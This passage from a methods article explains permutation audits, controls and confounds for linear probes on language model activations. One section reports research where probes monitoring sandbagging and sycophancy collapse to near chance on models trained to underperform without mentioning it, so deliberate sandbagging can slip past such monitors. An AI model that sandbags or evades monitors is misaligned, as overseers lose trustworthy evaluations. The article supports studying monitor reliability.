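For a finger-tapping task, also with 22 people, the null distribution was again well above 0.5, but the real AUROC lay in its upper tail. That classifier had learned something about the disease as well as the participants' identities. A small p-value under a leaky split can therefore be evidence of a real signal, but the AUROC is still inflated. The null distributions moved towards 0.5 when the data included more people, because individuals became harder to recognise.

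Two other medical studies confirm the mechanism directly. *Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism* trained classifiers on the same kind of split, and they identified individual children from their movements with 100% accuracy. *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features* (2026) trained a classifier only to recognise people from recordings of their brain activity. Looking up the diagnosis of each person it recognised separated depressed from healthy participants perfectly.

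Chaibub Neto and colleagues left the case of several labels per person to future work. For true/false pairs, swapping labels within pairs still gives the two statements in each pair opposite labels, so a leak should push accuracy with shuffled labels far below 0.5, as it does with the real labels.

When sentences come in pairs, a sentence-level shuffle can also hide a real effect. The earlier example had 100 true/false pairs, with a correlation of 0.8 within pairs and an average difference of 0.2. If the labels are shuffled across all 200 sentences, the null distribution has a standard deviation of about 0.14 and the p-value is about 0.08. Swapping labels only within pairs reduces the standard deviation to 0.066 and the p-value to about 0.001.

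### How many shuffles are possible

A small number of families sets a minimum p-value that running more shuffles cannot lower. Six templates, three per class, allow only 20 assignments of labels. Reversing every label changes the sign of the retrained probe's weights, so its predictions also reverse and its accuracy stays the same. The 20 assignments therefore form ten pairs with equal accuracy. Since the real labelling belongs to one of these pairs, the smallest possible p-value is 2/20, or 0.10.

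| Templates, half in each class | Distinct results | Smallest possible p |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 35 | 0.029 |
| 10 | 126 | 0.008 |
| 12 | 462 | 0.002 |
| 24 | 1,352,078 | below 0.000001 |

For $K$ templates split into two equal groups, Phipson and Smyth's formula gives $\binom{K}{K/2}/2$ distinct results. With $K$ true/false pairs, each pair can be swapped or not, and reversing all the labels gives the same result, so there are $2^{K-1}$ distinct results. The smallest possible p-value is 0.0625 with five pairs and 0.031 with six, the same limits as for the wild cluster bootstrap. The 100 grammaticality pairs are built from only five verbs, so their minimum is also 0.0625.

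Drawing 10,000 random shuffles of six templates' labels doesn't lower the smallest possible p-value, because about a tenth of the shuffles reproduce the real labelling or its mirror image, and these count as "at least as high" as the real result. A program that counts only strictly higher results would ignore these ties and could report a p-value of 0.0001.

Repeated draws have a milder effect in the other direction. According to *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014), the formula is exact when the random shuffles all give different results from each other and from the real labelling. When draws can repeat, the p-value it gives is slightly too large. Phipson and Smyth give an example with two groups of five tested in one direction, which allow 252 distinct results. If none of 100 random shuffles gives a result as high as the real one, the formula gives 0.0099, while the exact p-value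 is 0.0080. With six or eight templates, the simplest solution is to run every possible assignment once.

### The best of many layers

If a researcher reports the best accuracy over all layers, she has to compare it with the best accuracy over all layers in each shuffle. Comparing it with shuffled results from a single layer ignores the advantage of picking the best layer. Suppose she picks the best of 40 layers and gets an accuracy of 0.60, which has a p-value of 0.05 at any one layer. Without a signal, the chance of reaching 0.60 in at least one layer would be 5% if all layers gave the same scores and 87% if they were independent. For real layers, the chance is somewhere in between, and rerunning the scan for each shuffle accounts for their correlation.

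This works only if each shuffled labelling stays the same at every layer. Reshuffling at each layer would make the null scores of neighbouring layers unrelated. The best of 40 unrelated scores is usually higher than the best of 40 similar ones, so the test would be too strict.

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) runs this kind of audit on pairs of true and false statements, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". Its method subtracts one statement's activations from the other's in each pair, then takes the direction along which these differences are largest overall. In each of 200 shuffles, Vicidomini swapped the true and false labels at random within each pair, kept pairs whole in cross-validation and repeated the scan over all layers.

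For 45 pairs of well-known facts in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, the best layer had an AUROC of 0.938. With shuffled labels, the best layer averaged 0.588 rather than 0.5, because choosing the best layer raises the score even when the labels are meaningless. Of the 200 shuffles, 95% scored below 0.664 and none reached 0.938, so the p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005.

The p-value was also 0.005 for two harder datasets of 250 pairs, with AUROCs of 0.792 and 0.638. This is the lowest value that 200 shuffles can give, so it can't be used to rank the three results. An AUROC of 0.638 would not have been unusual among the shuffled results for the 45 well-known facts. It was significant here because larger datasets have narrower null distributions, so each dataset needs its own shuffles.

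Swapping labels within pairs does not change the direction that Vicidomini's method finds, because it only reverses the sign of some differences, and a difference and its negative lie along the same line. The labels determine only which end of the direction counts as true, so the method has much less freedom to fit noise than an ordinary probe. A logistic regression on the same pairs reached 0.989, but the p-value of 0.005 doesn't apply to it, because that probe uses the labels to choose its direction. It would need its own null distribution.

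*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026) shows how much the choice of summary statistic can matter in a label-shuffle audit. Mishra and colleagues trained probes on four language models to tell correct from incorrect answers to medical exam questions, then tested the probes on questions rewritten in four styles. With shuffled training labels, the AUROC averaged over all layers was 0.488. The main text presents this as evidence that the probes detect correctness.

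But the scores for real labels, 0.71 to 0.77, came from the best layer. The best layers of the shuffled probes had AUROCs between 0.497 and 0.622 across the 16 combinations of model and style, averaging about 0.56. Such values are expected even without any signal. With 100 correct and 100 incorrect test answers, the AUROC at a single layer would then have a standard deviation of about 0.04, and the best of a dozen or more layers will often be one or two standard deviations above 0.5. The real scores are still clearly higher, so the conclusion stands, but they should be compared with 0.56 or 0.62 rather than 0.488.

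The same principle applies to any other rule for reading a layer scan. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues wanted to find the first layer at which pocket information becomes readable. A natural rule, taking the first run of three consecutive layers above a threshold set by the shuffles, can place this layer far too early. In simulated data with a weak signal that began at stage 20, and with neighbouring stages correlated as in a real model, the rule placed the start at stage 1, because correlated noise that crosses a threshold tends to stay above it for several layers.

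They therefore applied the rule to the shuffled runs as well, comparing each run with thresholds computed from the others. The three-layer rule found a signal in 12% to 17% of runs that had none, against an intended 5%. A five-layer rule did so in 4% to 7%. They could measure this only because they had used the same shuffle at every layer. A different shuffle at each layer would have broken up the long stretches of noise across layers and made the three-layer rule look safe.

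### Training labels, test labels or both

In *MVPA Permutation Schemes*, Etzel and Braver (2013) compare several ways to assign shuffled labels in cross-validation. They study multi-voxel pattern analysis (MVPA), which trains classifiers on patterns of brain activity from scans. A "dataset-wise" scheme shuffles the labels once, before cross-validation, and uses the same shuffled labels in every fold. A "fold-wise" scheme reshuffles them in each fold.

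In a blog post about the paper, Etzel gives p-values from two simulated datasets. Within each column, the data are the same and only the shuffling scheme differs.

| Labels shuffled | When | First dataset | Second dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and test | Once, before cross-validation | 0.013 | 0.061 |
| Training only | Once, before cross-validation | 0.002 | 0.036 |
| Training and test | Afresh in each fold | 0.001 | 0.032 |
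| Training only | Afresh in each fold | 0.005 | 0.028 |

For the second dataset, three of the four schemes give a significant result at 5%. Shuffling all labels once before cross-validation does not, and Etzel considers it the most rigorous choice for data like these. Two simulations can't show which scheme has the right error rate, and Etzel doesn't claim that they represent real scans. A better argument for shuffling once is that the folds in the real analysis share most of their training data, with the same labels each time, so their accuracies are related. Reshuffling the labels in each fold removes that relationship, so the average over folds varies less than it should.

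Shuffling all the labels before the split is also the only one of these schemes that reveals family leakage. If the researcher shuffles only the training labels, a memorising probe learns a random label for each template, which matches the real test label about half the time, so the null accuracy averages 0.50 even though the split leaks. Shuffling only the test labels has the same result. Mishra and colleagues shuffled only the training labels, so their audit could not have revealed a leak, but they had already kept both answers to each question on the same side of the split.

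Training-only shuffles also produce a wider null distribution as the signal in the activations gets stronger, which makes the real result harder to distinguish from the shuffled ones. For example, a shuffle may leave eight of the twelve emergency templates with their correct label. The probe then learns a weaker version of the real distinction and can score well above chance on the real test labels. If a shuffle leaves only four correct, the probe can score well below chance.

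Shuffling only the test labels takes much less compute, because the probe doesn't need retraining. It suits testing whether a finished probe predicts the labels of new families in a separate test set better than chance. The researcher should still shuffle whole families. If she chose the layer by its test score, she has to repeat that choice for each shuffle.

Lu and Yan (2026), in *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?*, used test-label shuffles to study a similar choice. They examined 12 programs that learn from normal graphs, such as molecules, and flag unusual ones. Training uses no labelled anomalies, but the benchmark's code keeps whichever saved version of each program scores best on the test labels. This raised the average AUROC by 5.3 percentage points over using the last version. When Lu and Yan shuffled the test labels and picked the best version again, the gain was still 3.8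 points. They caution that the ratio of the two gains doesn't measure how much of the real gain was noise, partly because the shuffled comparison searched every saved version, whereas the benchmark's rule can stop early.

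## What can a shuffle audit catch, and what does it miss?

A label-shuffle audit gives a p-value, and the centre of its null distribution is also worth checking. If shuffled results average well above chance, some step of the analysis produces good scores without any signal. Family leakage does this when every template has a single label, and several common ways of choosing or reporting a score do it too.

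### Faults that move the null

A shuffle audit can catch the inflation that comes from choosing a layer by its test score. If the 80 layers in the emergency experiment vary as much as ten independent ones would, the best shuffled layer averages about 0.59 instead of 0.50. The researcher shouldn't subtract this 0.09 difference from her score, though. When one layer carries a strong signal, it would usually rank first anyway, so choosing it by test score inflates its score much less.

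Every step that uses the labels has to be repeated after each shuffle, not just the choice of layer. Suppose she keeps the 50 activation dimensions that best separate the classes in all her data, and only then divides the sentences into folds. Because the test labels helped choose the probe's inputs, the probe will score above chance even on pure noise. She can detect this fault by repeating the selection after each shuffle, since the null will then rise too. If she shuffles only after selecting, the null stays at 0.50 and she will miss the fault.

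Some experimenters report the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC, so a probe that ranks the two classes the wrong way round still gets a good score. Without a signal, the AUROC of independent examples scatters around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about

$$s=\sqrt{\frac{n_++n_-+1}{12\,n_+n_-}}.$$

Taking the larger value folds the lower half of this distribution onto the upper half, so the resulting null never falls below 0.5 and averages $0.5+s\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or roughly $0.5+0.8s$.

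*Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early-Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar, 2026) uses this score. Its probes predict, from an early point in a model's reasoning about a competition mathematics problem, whether the model will finish within 10,000 tokens. About 124 of the 200 attempts finished and 76 did not. With those counts, $s$ is about 0.042, and probes with no signal would have an average folded score of about 0.53. Probes on the first and last of the model's 28 layers scored 0.536 and 0.541, so they are at chance.

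The best layer scored 0.608. The best of 28 folded null scores would typically be about 0.57 if the layers varied like five independent ones, and about 0.60 if all 28 were independent, so 0.608 is weak evidence. Oladri and colleagues had picked another layer before the scan, and its scores are more convincing. They ranged from 0.561 to 0.615 at nine points in the reasoning, although all nine came from the same 200 attempts. Folding within each of the five test folds before averaging would be worse, because each fold has only about 40 attempts and the null average would rise to about 0.58.

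Oladri and colleagues fold the score because the sign of a linear probe can be ambiguous. That is true of methods that find a direction without labels, but a logistic regression learns the sign from its training labels, so if it ranks the test examples backwards, its predictions are wrong. Folding also makes the far-below-chance scores that reveal a pair leak look good. When a method doesn't determine the sign, the researcher can set it using the training data and report the unfolded test AUROC.

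When classes are unequal, the null for accuracy moves for a different reason. Suppose 18 of the 24 templates were routine and 6 were emergencies. A probe that always answered "routine" would be right 75% of the time. One that answered "routine" at random for three quarters of the sentences would be right $0.75^2+0.25^2=62.5\%$ of the time. Shuffled accuracies would therefore centre between these values, depending on how strongly the penalty pushes the probe towards the majority answer. An accuracy of 0.72 could be chance, although it is far above 0.50.

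The audit reveals this only if the shuffle keeps the counts at 18 routine and 6 emergency labels. If the researcher instead assigned each template's label by coin toss, the null would centre on 0.50. Balanced accuracy and AUROC avoid the problem.

Chance accuracy can differ from one divided by the number of classes even when the classes are balanced overall. *Refit the Probe* (2026) trains probes to read a running state at each position in a sequence. In one task the state is one of the six possible orderings of three objects, so uniform random guessing would score 0.167. But some states are more common at certain positions, so guessing from the position alone scores 0.177. The paper shuffles whole sequences of labels, which keeps each label at its original position, and probes trained on the shuffled labels average between 0.175 and 0.179. The real probes score at least 0.938, so the difference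 between 0.167 and 0.177 hardly matters here, but it would for a weak effect.

A shuffle audit cannot detect faults that destroy a signal. If a sorting error pairs each activation with another sentence's label, the labels are already shuffled before the audit starts. The result then falls in the middle of the null distribution, as it would if the model did not represent urgency.

### Confounds that survive the shuffle

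The more serious limit is that a probe can pass the audit by relying on the wrong feature. Shuffling breaks the link between the labels and everything else about the sentences, including length, vocabulary and format. Suppose the researcher's emergency templates are mostly short and her routine ones mostly long. A probe that relies on length will do well on the real labels. After a shuffle, length no longer predicts the label, so the same kind of probe scores about 0.50 and the p-value is small.

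The p-value is correct, because the activations do carry information related to the label. But rejecting the null hypothesis that they carry none does not show which property the probe uses.

Probes for evaluation awareness have this problem. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* used a two-by-two set of prompts and a series of rewrites to partly separate a prompt's purpose from its format. The probes responded overwhelmingly to the structured layout typical of benchmarks and did not generalise across free-form prompts, whatever their style. These probes would easily have passed a shuffle audit, because benchmark layout predicts the real labels almost perfectly but does not predict shuffled ones.

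Text can also reveal the label directly. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* examines probes that monitor models for sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), sycophancy and bias. The system prompt may instruct the model to misbehave, or the model may describe the behaviour in its written reasoning. When the experimenters removed these tokens, the probes' AUROC fell by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. People normally filter out such text when they evaluate monitors that read a model's output, but often leave it in when they evaluate probes.

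The study also trained models to show a behaviour without mentioning it. On these models, the AUROC for bias fell from 0.74 in the unfiltered evaluation to 0.58, and the AUROC for sandbagging fell from 0.89 to 0.51. Part of the drop may have another cause, since a model trained to sandbag may represent the behaviour differently from one instructed to do so. But a sandbagging monitor with an AUROC of 0.51 is useless on such a model, and a shuffle audit of the original 0.89 result would not have revealed the problem.

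### A scorer that prefers the first reply

Whether a shuffle exposes a confound can depend on the step at which the researcher changes the labels. Kirin's study of human preference includes an example with enough detail to work out the result. Besides linear probes, the study used an evaluator, a small neural network that takes the activations for two replies and outputs a score for which one people preferred. An early version of the study tested the evaluator with the preferred reply always first, which gives 94.9% accuracy on 8,552 test pairs. Accuracy falls to 19.2% when the preferred reply is second.

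The evaluator judged each pair in both orders. It chose whichever reply came first both times for 75.8% of pairs, the preferred reply both times for 19.1%, the rejected reply both times for 5.0%, and whichever reply came second both times for 0.1%.

Suppose an auditor keeps the trained evaluator and tosses a coin for each pair to decide which reply to call "preferred". If she then rebuilds the input with that reply first, half of the pairs keep their original order, and the evaluator is right on 94.9% of them. The other half now have the rejected reply first, under the label "preferred", and the evaluator picks it 80.8% of the time. The null accuracy is therefore

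$$\frac{94.9\%+80.8\%}{2}\approx 87.9\%.$$

The null averages 88% where chance should be 50%, which reveals the bias. An auditor who looked only at the p-value would miss it and approve the result, because the real 94.9% is about 26 standard deviations above the null average. The standard deviation is only about 0.27 percentage points, because only the 24% of pairs on which the evaluator doesn't simply follow the order can change from one shuffle to the next.

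If she instead scores the pairs first and flips the labels afterwards, the evaluator's choices stay the same and match the labels half the time. The null is therefore 50%, and the audit does not detect the bias.

The effect of retraining the evaluator for each shuffle is harder to predict. Kirin trained the evaluator with the replies in random order, so it did not learn from the labels to prefer the first one. If retrained evaluators developed similar biases in random directions, the null would average 50%, but single runs could be far above or below it. An auditor who plotted the distribution would see this spread.

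Kirin had checked the effect of reply order at the time by swapping the replies in 100 pairs. The original and swapped scores had a correlation of −0.94, but this couldn't rule out a constant bias toward the first reply, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change a correlation. Scoring each pair in both orders and combining the results avoids this problem and gives an accuracy of 64.7%.

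The bias also led to a false account of how the evaluator learned. The evaluator's accuracy seemed to peak at 95.2% after the second pass through the training data and fall to 62.4% by the fifth, and Kirin had attributed the peak to the learning-rate schedule. When the replies were scored in both orders, accuracy stayed between 63.7% and 65.3% throughout, while the preference for the first reply rose and fell.

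### Comparisons that test one explanation each

Other comparisons can test explanations that an ordinary shuffle leaves open.

| Comparison | What a higher real score shows |
|---|---|
| Labels shuffled among all templates | The activations carry something related to the label |
| Labels shuffled among templates of similar length | The relation goes beyond length |
| A classifier that sees only word counts, length or format | The probe finds more than this classifier gets from the text |
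| Random directions in the same activations | The learned direction separates the classes better than an arbitrary one |
| The same architecture with random weights | Training made the property easier to read |
| A control task with one random label per word | The probe did more than memorise words |

**Shuffles within strata.** To test whether length explains a probe's accuracy, the researcher groups her templates by length and shuffles labels only within each group. Suppose nine of the 12 shortest templates are emergencies and only three of the 12 longest are. A probe that reads only length can get 75% right. An ordinary shuffle removes that advantage. A shuffle within each half keeps nine emergencies among the short templates and three among the long ones, so a retrained probe can still score up to 75% from length, and the probe trained on the true labels has to beat that score.

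If all 12 short templates were emergencies, no shuffle inside a group would change any label, and the p-value would be 1. That is the right result, because such data cannot separate urgency from length. Splitting the templates into a short half and a long half still leaves length differences within each half, so the groups must be narrower. Narrower groups, however, allow fewer distinct shuffles.

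The effect on published results can be large. In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested probes in two safety classifiers under 19 conditions each. Shuffling labels within length groups reduced the number that passed from 17 to 6 in one classifier and from 12 to 7 in the other. The outcome was the same with 5, 10 or 20 groups.

Labels can be shuffled within groups defined by any measured property. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) copies hidden states (activations) from a model's written reasoning into runs where the model answers directly. Its probes predict which states lead to the right answer. States from early in the reasoning do so more often, so a probe could score well by recognising position alone. The experimenters therefore shuffled labels only among states from the same position. All 50 probes at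 the main layers still scored higher on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in the other.

A researcher can also give the suspected features to a separate classifier as a baseline. In Kirin's study, a rule that always picks the longer reply is right for 51.8% of pairs. A regression on length and the overall size of the activations reaches 52.9%, and the linear probe beats it by 8.6 points (interval 7.2 to 10.1). Kirin notes that this comparison rules out the simplest shortcuts but doesn't measure how much the probe relies on length in other ways.

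If a text baseline matches the probe, there is no longer a reason to believe that the probe has found anything deeper, although the two may use different features. The activations are computed from the text, so a sufficiently powerful text classifier could match any probe. The comparison is therefore informative when the baseline is limited to features the researcher wants to rule out, such as word counts or punctuation.

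*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses several controls to study when models acquire abilities such as subject–verb agreement during training. A probe that sees only the prompt's tokens tests for surface features. A probe on random numbers tests whether the classifier can fit unrelated inputs, and a probe on the untrained model shows what is readable from the start. Probes trained on shuffled labels stayed below 0.56. A separate analysis of word categories shuffled labels only among words with similar properties, including frequency and length.

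### When almost any direction works

A probe trained on one dataset and applied to another needs a different comparison. For example, Yen's probe for overridden years was trained on contradictory question-answering passages and tested on claims from biographies. The model had restored the biography's true year in 108 of the test claims and copied the wrong one in 62. The probe separated the two groups with an AUROC of up to 0.98, at layer 28. One would expect a high AUROC if both groups involve the same internal conflict as the training data.

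Yen also scored the claims with 1,000 random directions. At layer 28, the middle 95% of their AUROCs ran from 0.09 to 0.91. The two groups' activations evidently differ so much that a random direction often separates them, with either group scoring higher. Yen suggests that a few high-variance directions cause this, but did not test it.

Shuffling the claims' labels doesn't reveal the problem. With 108 claims in one group and 62 in the other, shuffled labels give AUROCs with a standard deviation of only about 0.046. A random direction with an AUROC of 0.80 would be more than six standard deviations above 0.5, so it would pass the audit. Yen's own label permutation, which allowed for the choice of layer, gave a p-value of 0.0005, the lowest possible with 2,000 shuffles. This shows that the claims differ in a way related to the label, but not that the direction learned from contradictory passages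 has any special connection with those claims.

Probes retrained on shuffled labels give a third comparison. At layers 23 and 25, the real probe had AUROCs of 0.79 and 0.84. Both were above the 95% range of 30 probes Yen trained on shuffled labels, but below the 97.5th percentile for random directions (0.92 and 0.91). Yen therefore does not count these layers as evidence of a signal. That seems right, especially because the upper limit of a 95% range from only 30 probes depends on the one or two highest scores.

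After a correction for testing 21 layers, the probe beat the random directions only at layer 28, with an adjusted p-value of 0.02. That p-value rose to 0.15 when Yen drew random directions that favoured the dimensions along which the claims' activations vary most. This is a stricter test, because such directions are more likely to pick up any large differences between the claims. Before running these comparisons, Yen had decided that the probe should beat the random directions at half of the layers or more, and it did not.

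The same comparisons can serve as controls when an experimenter changes a model's activations instead of only reading them. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* shifts activations along a probe's direction to test whether the model's judgements of blame change. It repeats each shift at the same layer and size along a random direction and along the direction of a probe trained on shuffled labels. If these control shifts changed the judgements just as much, the effect would come from disturbing the model, not from the property the probe had learned.

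### Random models and the dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Their analysis found brain regions whose activity appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures. They had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, which was common practice at the time.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the idea to language models. It tests BERT, an early language model, with random weights in place of trained ones. Although this model had learned nothing, a probe on its activations predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance. A search without correction for multiple comparisons also found many significant correlations between single components and sentiment.

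A correction for multiple tests removes the correlations, as it did for the salmon. The probe's success is harder to dismiss because it isn't a statistical accident. A random network still gives each word its own vector, so a review's average activation reflects its words, and words such as "terrible" predict sentiment. A label shuffle gives a null near 0.50 and confirms that the signal is real, but it cannot show that the signal came from the words rather than from anything the model had learned.

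The paper therefore proposes a test that keeps the labels and randomises the model. It retrains the probe on many models with random weights, counts how many do at least as well as the real model, and calculates the p-value with the same formula as a label shuffle. With 100 random models and 1,000 review sentences, every layer of the trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but the test could not distinguish any layer from the random models, although the trained model's advantage grew in the later layers.

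For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random models. The other layers may still contain the information, since the paper points out that much of it is already in the vectors for individual words and survives a pass through random layers. The comparison measures what training added, so researchers don't need it if they only want to know whether a property is readable.

The choice of which weights to randomise also matters. In a third test, on the coordinates of named places, the experimenters kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above them. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. Random layers lowered the figure to about 38%, while trained layers raised it slightly. The trained layers therefore add some geographical structure, but most of it comes from the word vectors.

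The paper also lists randomly rotated activations as a possible null. This would test nothing for an ordinary linear probe, because the probe can rotate its weights in the same way and make the same predictions, without changing a penalty on the weights' overall size. Rotation is more useful for testing claims about single components, such as individual neurons.

### Control tasks and selectivity

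The best-known control in probing research is older than most of these comparisons. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang wanted to know whether a successful probe had found linguistic structure in a model's activations or had simply learned the task itself. A probe can learn their control task, with its fixed random label for each word, only by memorising words. They defined selectivity as the difference between two accuracies:

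$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real task}-\text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

For parts of speech, the linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network with one hidden layer scored about the same on the real task (97.3%) but reached 92.8% on the control task, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Reducing its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 points and barely lowered accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off part of the input during training, was the most popular way to constrain such probes, but it did not reliably help.

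Selectivity could also reverse a comparison between layers. In ELMo, the model Hewitt and Liang studied, probes identified parts of speech slightly more accurately from the first layer than from the second (97.2% compared with 96.6%). But selectivity was higher for the second layer (31.4 compared with 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's accuracy may be slightly higher because individual words are easier to recognise from it.

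Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the distinction between finding structure and learning the task as a "false dichotomy". They define the goal of probing as estimating mutual information, the amount by which knowing the activation $R$ reduces uncertainty about the label $T$. A probe $q$ gives a lower bound on it:

$$I(T;R)\ \ge\ H(T)-H_q(T\mid R).$$

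Here $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the activation, and $H_q(T\mid R)$ is the probe's average prediction loss. A better probe has a lower loss and gives a tighter bound. On this view, a researcher should use the most accurate probe available, because a weaker one would only underestimate the information.

Pimentel and colleagues propose control functions in place of control tasks. A control function $c$ keeps only part of the information in an activation, such as the identity of the word. The gain, $I(T;R)-I(T;c(R))$, is the information about the label $T$ that the rest of the activation $R$ adds. For parts of speech in BERT, they found a positive gain in only five of eleven languages, because most words have much the same part of speech in any context.

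A control task measures how well a probe can memorise arbitrary labels for words, while a control function measures how well the word predicts its real label. The gain over the control function is the more direct measure for a claim that a model uses context to work out grammar.

But Pimentel and colleagues themselves conclude that, by the information-theoretic argument, there is little reason to probe a model at all. A model computes its activations from the sentence, so they can't contain more information about the label than the sentence does. Most experimenters want to know whether the model has made a property easy to read, and Pimentel and colleagues call for a formal definition of that ease. Restricting the probe to a linear function is one rough way to define it, so their objection doesn't make simple probes pointless.

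Control tasks remain in use. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) uses selectivity instead of raw accuracy to track when 12 linguistic concepts become readable during training. For properties of two- or three-word sequences, the control task gives each sequence its own random label.

In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), the control prevented a false claim. On a task about the colours of objects, probes placed the right answer among their ten best guesses at least 82% of the time in all six models. The control probes did as well or better, probably because ten guesses cover most of the common colours. But on a task that involved naming a word's broader category, the probes for two of the models scored at least 0.93, while their control probes scored no more than 0.20.

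Not every experiment needs such a control. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) argues that its probes for counting characters cannot succeed by memorising a label for each word. A split that keeps all occurrences of a word in one fold also stops a probe from succeeding this way. No test word appears in the training data, so the probe cannot predict the random labels, control accuracy falls to chance, and selectivity becomes accuracy minus chance.

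*Cosine Misleads* (2026) uses the name for something closer to an ordinary label shuffle. It gives each question in a visual benchmark a random answer from A to D and attributes any above-chance control accuracy to the probe's capacity. But if each question occurs only once, memorising its label cannot help with held-out questions, so even a very flexible probe should score about 25% on them. If the random answers are drawn with equal probability, the control would also miss any accuracy a probe gains on the real labels by guessing the most common letter.

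*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes control tasks as assigning random labels to inputs, but omits the rule that repeated words keep their label. It interprets high selectivity as evidence that the activations genuinely encode the target property. High selectivity doesn't support that conclusion, with or without the rule. If emergency messages are shorter than routine ones, a probe that relies on length will do well on the real labels and badly on random ones, so its selectivity will be high.

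## How do positive controls show that the pipeline can detect an effect?

If the emergency probe had scored 0.50 instead of 0.60, that could have meant either that the model's activations carry no readable information about urgency or that the pipeline lost it, for example by saving the vector of the wrong token. A shuffle audit can't separate these explanations, because the probe would score about 0.50 on shuffled labels either way. A positive control can separate them by testing the same pipeline on an effect that the researcher knows is present. If the pipeline misses that effect too, its chance-level score for urgency is not evidence about the model.

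### A duplicated start token

Yen developed the probes for overridden years on Qwen2.5-7B and also ran the pipeline on Mistral-7B, where the AUROC was 0.534, with an interval of 0.48 to 0.59. But the pipeline had duplicated the start token of every prompt. The result may therefore reflect this error rather than a property of Mistral, even though a retrained probe gave the same value as the published one.

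Input to many language models should begin with a special start token. A chat template, which wraps a message in the markers used in training, often adds this token. If a program then tokenises the wrapped text with the default settings, the tokeniser adds a second one. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) describes this fault in the published code of a detector for malicious instructions hidden in a model's input. The extra token shifted every later token by one position, so the code measured attention over the wrong stretches of text. Setting `add_special_tokens=False` stops the tokeniser from adding the second token.

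If a prompt has a second start token, a probe that finds its token by counting from the end would still read the right position, but the vector there might be different. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) reports that models trained with the start token always in first place rely on it to form an attention sink, a token that receives a large share of attention whatever the text. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that repeated tokens can attract about as much attention as the first one. A second start token could therefore disturb the model's computation, although Yen did not investigate the mechanism.

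When Yen removed the duplicate, the selected layer and the AUROC both changed. Yen does not interpret the corrected result as evidence that the probe detects overridden years in Mistral, because there was no comparison with random directions for that model, and random directions had scored as high as 0.91 on Qwen. Yen claims only that tokenisation can change a study's conclusion.

A researcher can rule out this fault by printing the first few tokens of a prompt and the token whose vector she saves, but she needs positive controls to detect faults she hasn't thought of.

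### Three controls and the stages they test

For one positive control, the researcher relabels her 24 templates by a property that probes are known to read, such as whether the request is a question or a statement. She then reruns the analysis with the same activations, folds and test. The new label should be the same throughout each template and split the templates twelve and twelve, as urgency does. A label that varied within each template would be easier to detect, because the shared wording would cancel out. She should also have six emergency templates on each side, so that the probe can't succeed by reading urgency.

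In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) gave language models puzzles with several candidate answers and saved the activation just before the model's written reasoning first named a wrong candidate. One probe predicted the candidate the model was about to name, and another probe of the same design predicted its final answer. In Qwen3.5-4B, the first probe was right in 96.6% of 353 puzzles, against a chance level of 23.4%. The second was right in 22.1%, against a chance level of 18.6%. The first probe's high score shows that faulty extraction can't explain the second probe's low one, because both probes read the same vectors. It doesn't rule out an error in the final-answer labels, which the first probe didn't use.

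The easy property later revealed a training failure. When Han, Kim and Jeon switched to a more complex probe that reads all the preceding tokens, the probes for the next candidate did not train reliably on these puzzles. In one model, training loss improved for only 2 of 12 probes. They therefore reported no accuracies for either property. They did not test the cause, which could involve the puzzle labels as well as the probe. They also did not conclude that the information was missing from the activations.

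In one positive control, the researcher plants a label in the text. She randomly assigns new labels to the templates, again with six emergency templates for each label. She adds "on Tuesday" to every sentence with one label and "on Thursday" to every sentence with the other, then runs the language model again. The phrases are similar in length, so only the day reveals the label. She should place the phrase near the beginning, so that the model must carry the information forward to the token whose activations she reads.

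An experimenter can also add a known signal to the model's activations while it runs. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* injects one of nine known sentences into the activations at an early layer and trains a probe to identify it from the activations at later layers. Its main setting uses the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3, with the injection at layer 0 and the probe at layer 24. As a control, this would test whether the code saves activations that carry the signal, but not how it prepares the text.

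**A vector added to saved activations.** Here the researcher changes the numbers on disk. For sentence $i$ with planted label $z_i$, which is +1 or −1, she computes

$$h_i'=h_i+\alpha\,z_i\,v,$$

where $v$ is a direction of length 1 and $\alpha$ is the strength. If the activations have a standard deviation of $\sigma_v$ along $v$ and are roughly normal, a probe that read only this direction would get a share $\Phi(\alpha/\sigma_v)$ of the sentences right, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A strength of $0.44\,\sigma_v$ would give 0.67. A trained probe has to find the direction first, so its accuracy can be quite different.

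This control bypasses tokenisation and extraction, so it would work just as well if the saved vectors came from the wrong token or were random numbers. But it lets the researcher set the strength exactly and repeat the test thousands of times without running the language model.

| Stage | Known property | Phrase in the text | Vector in saved activations |
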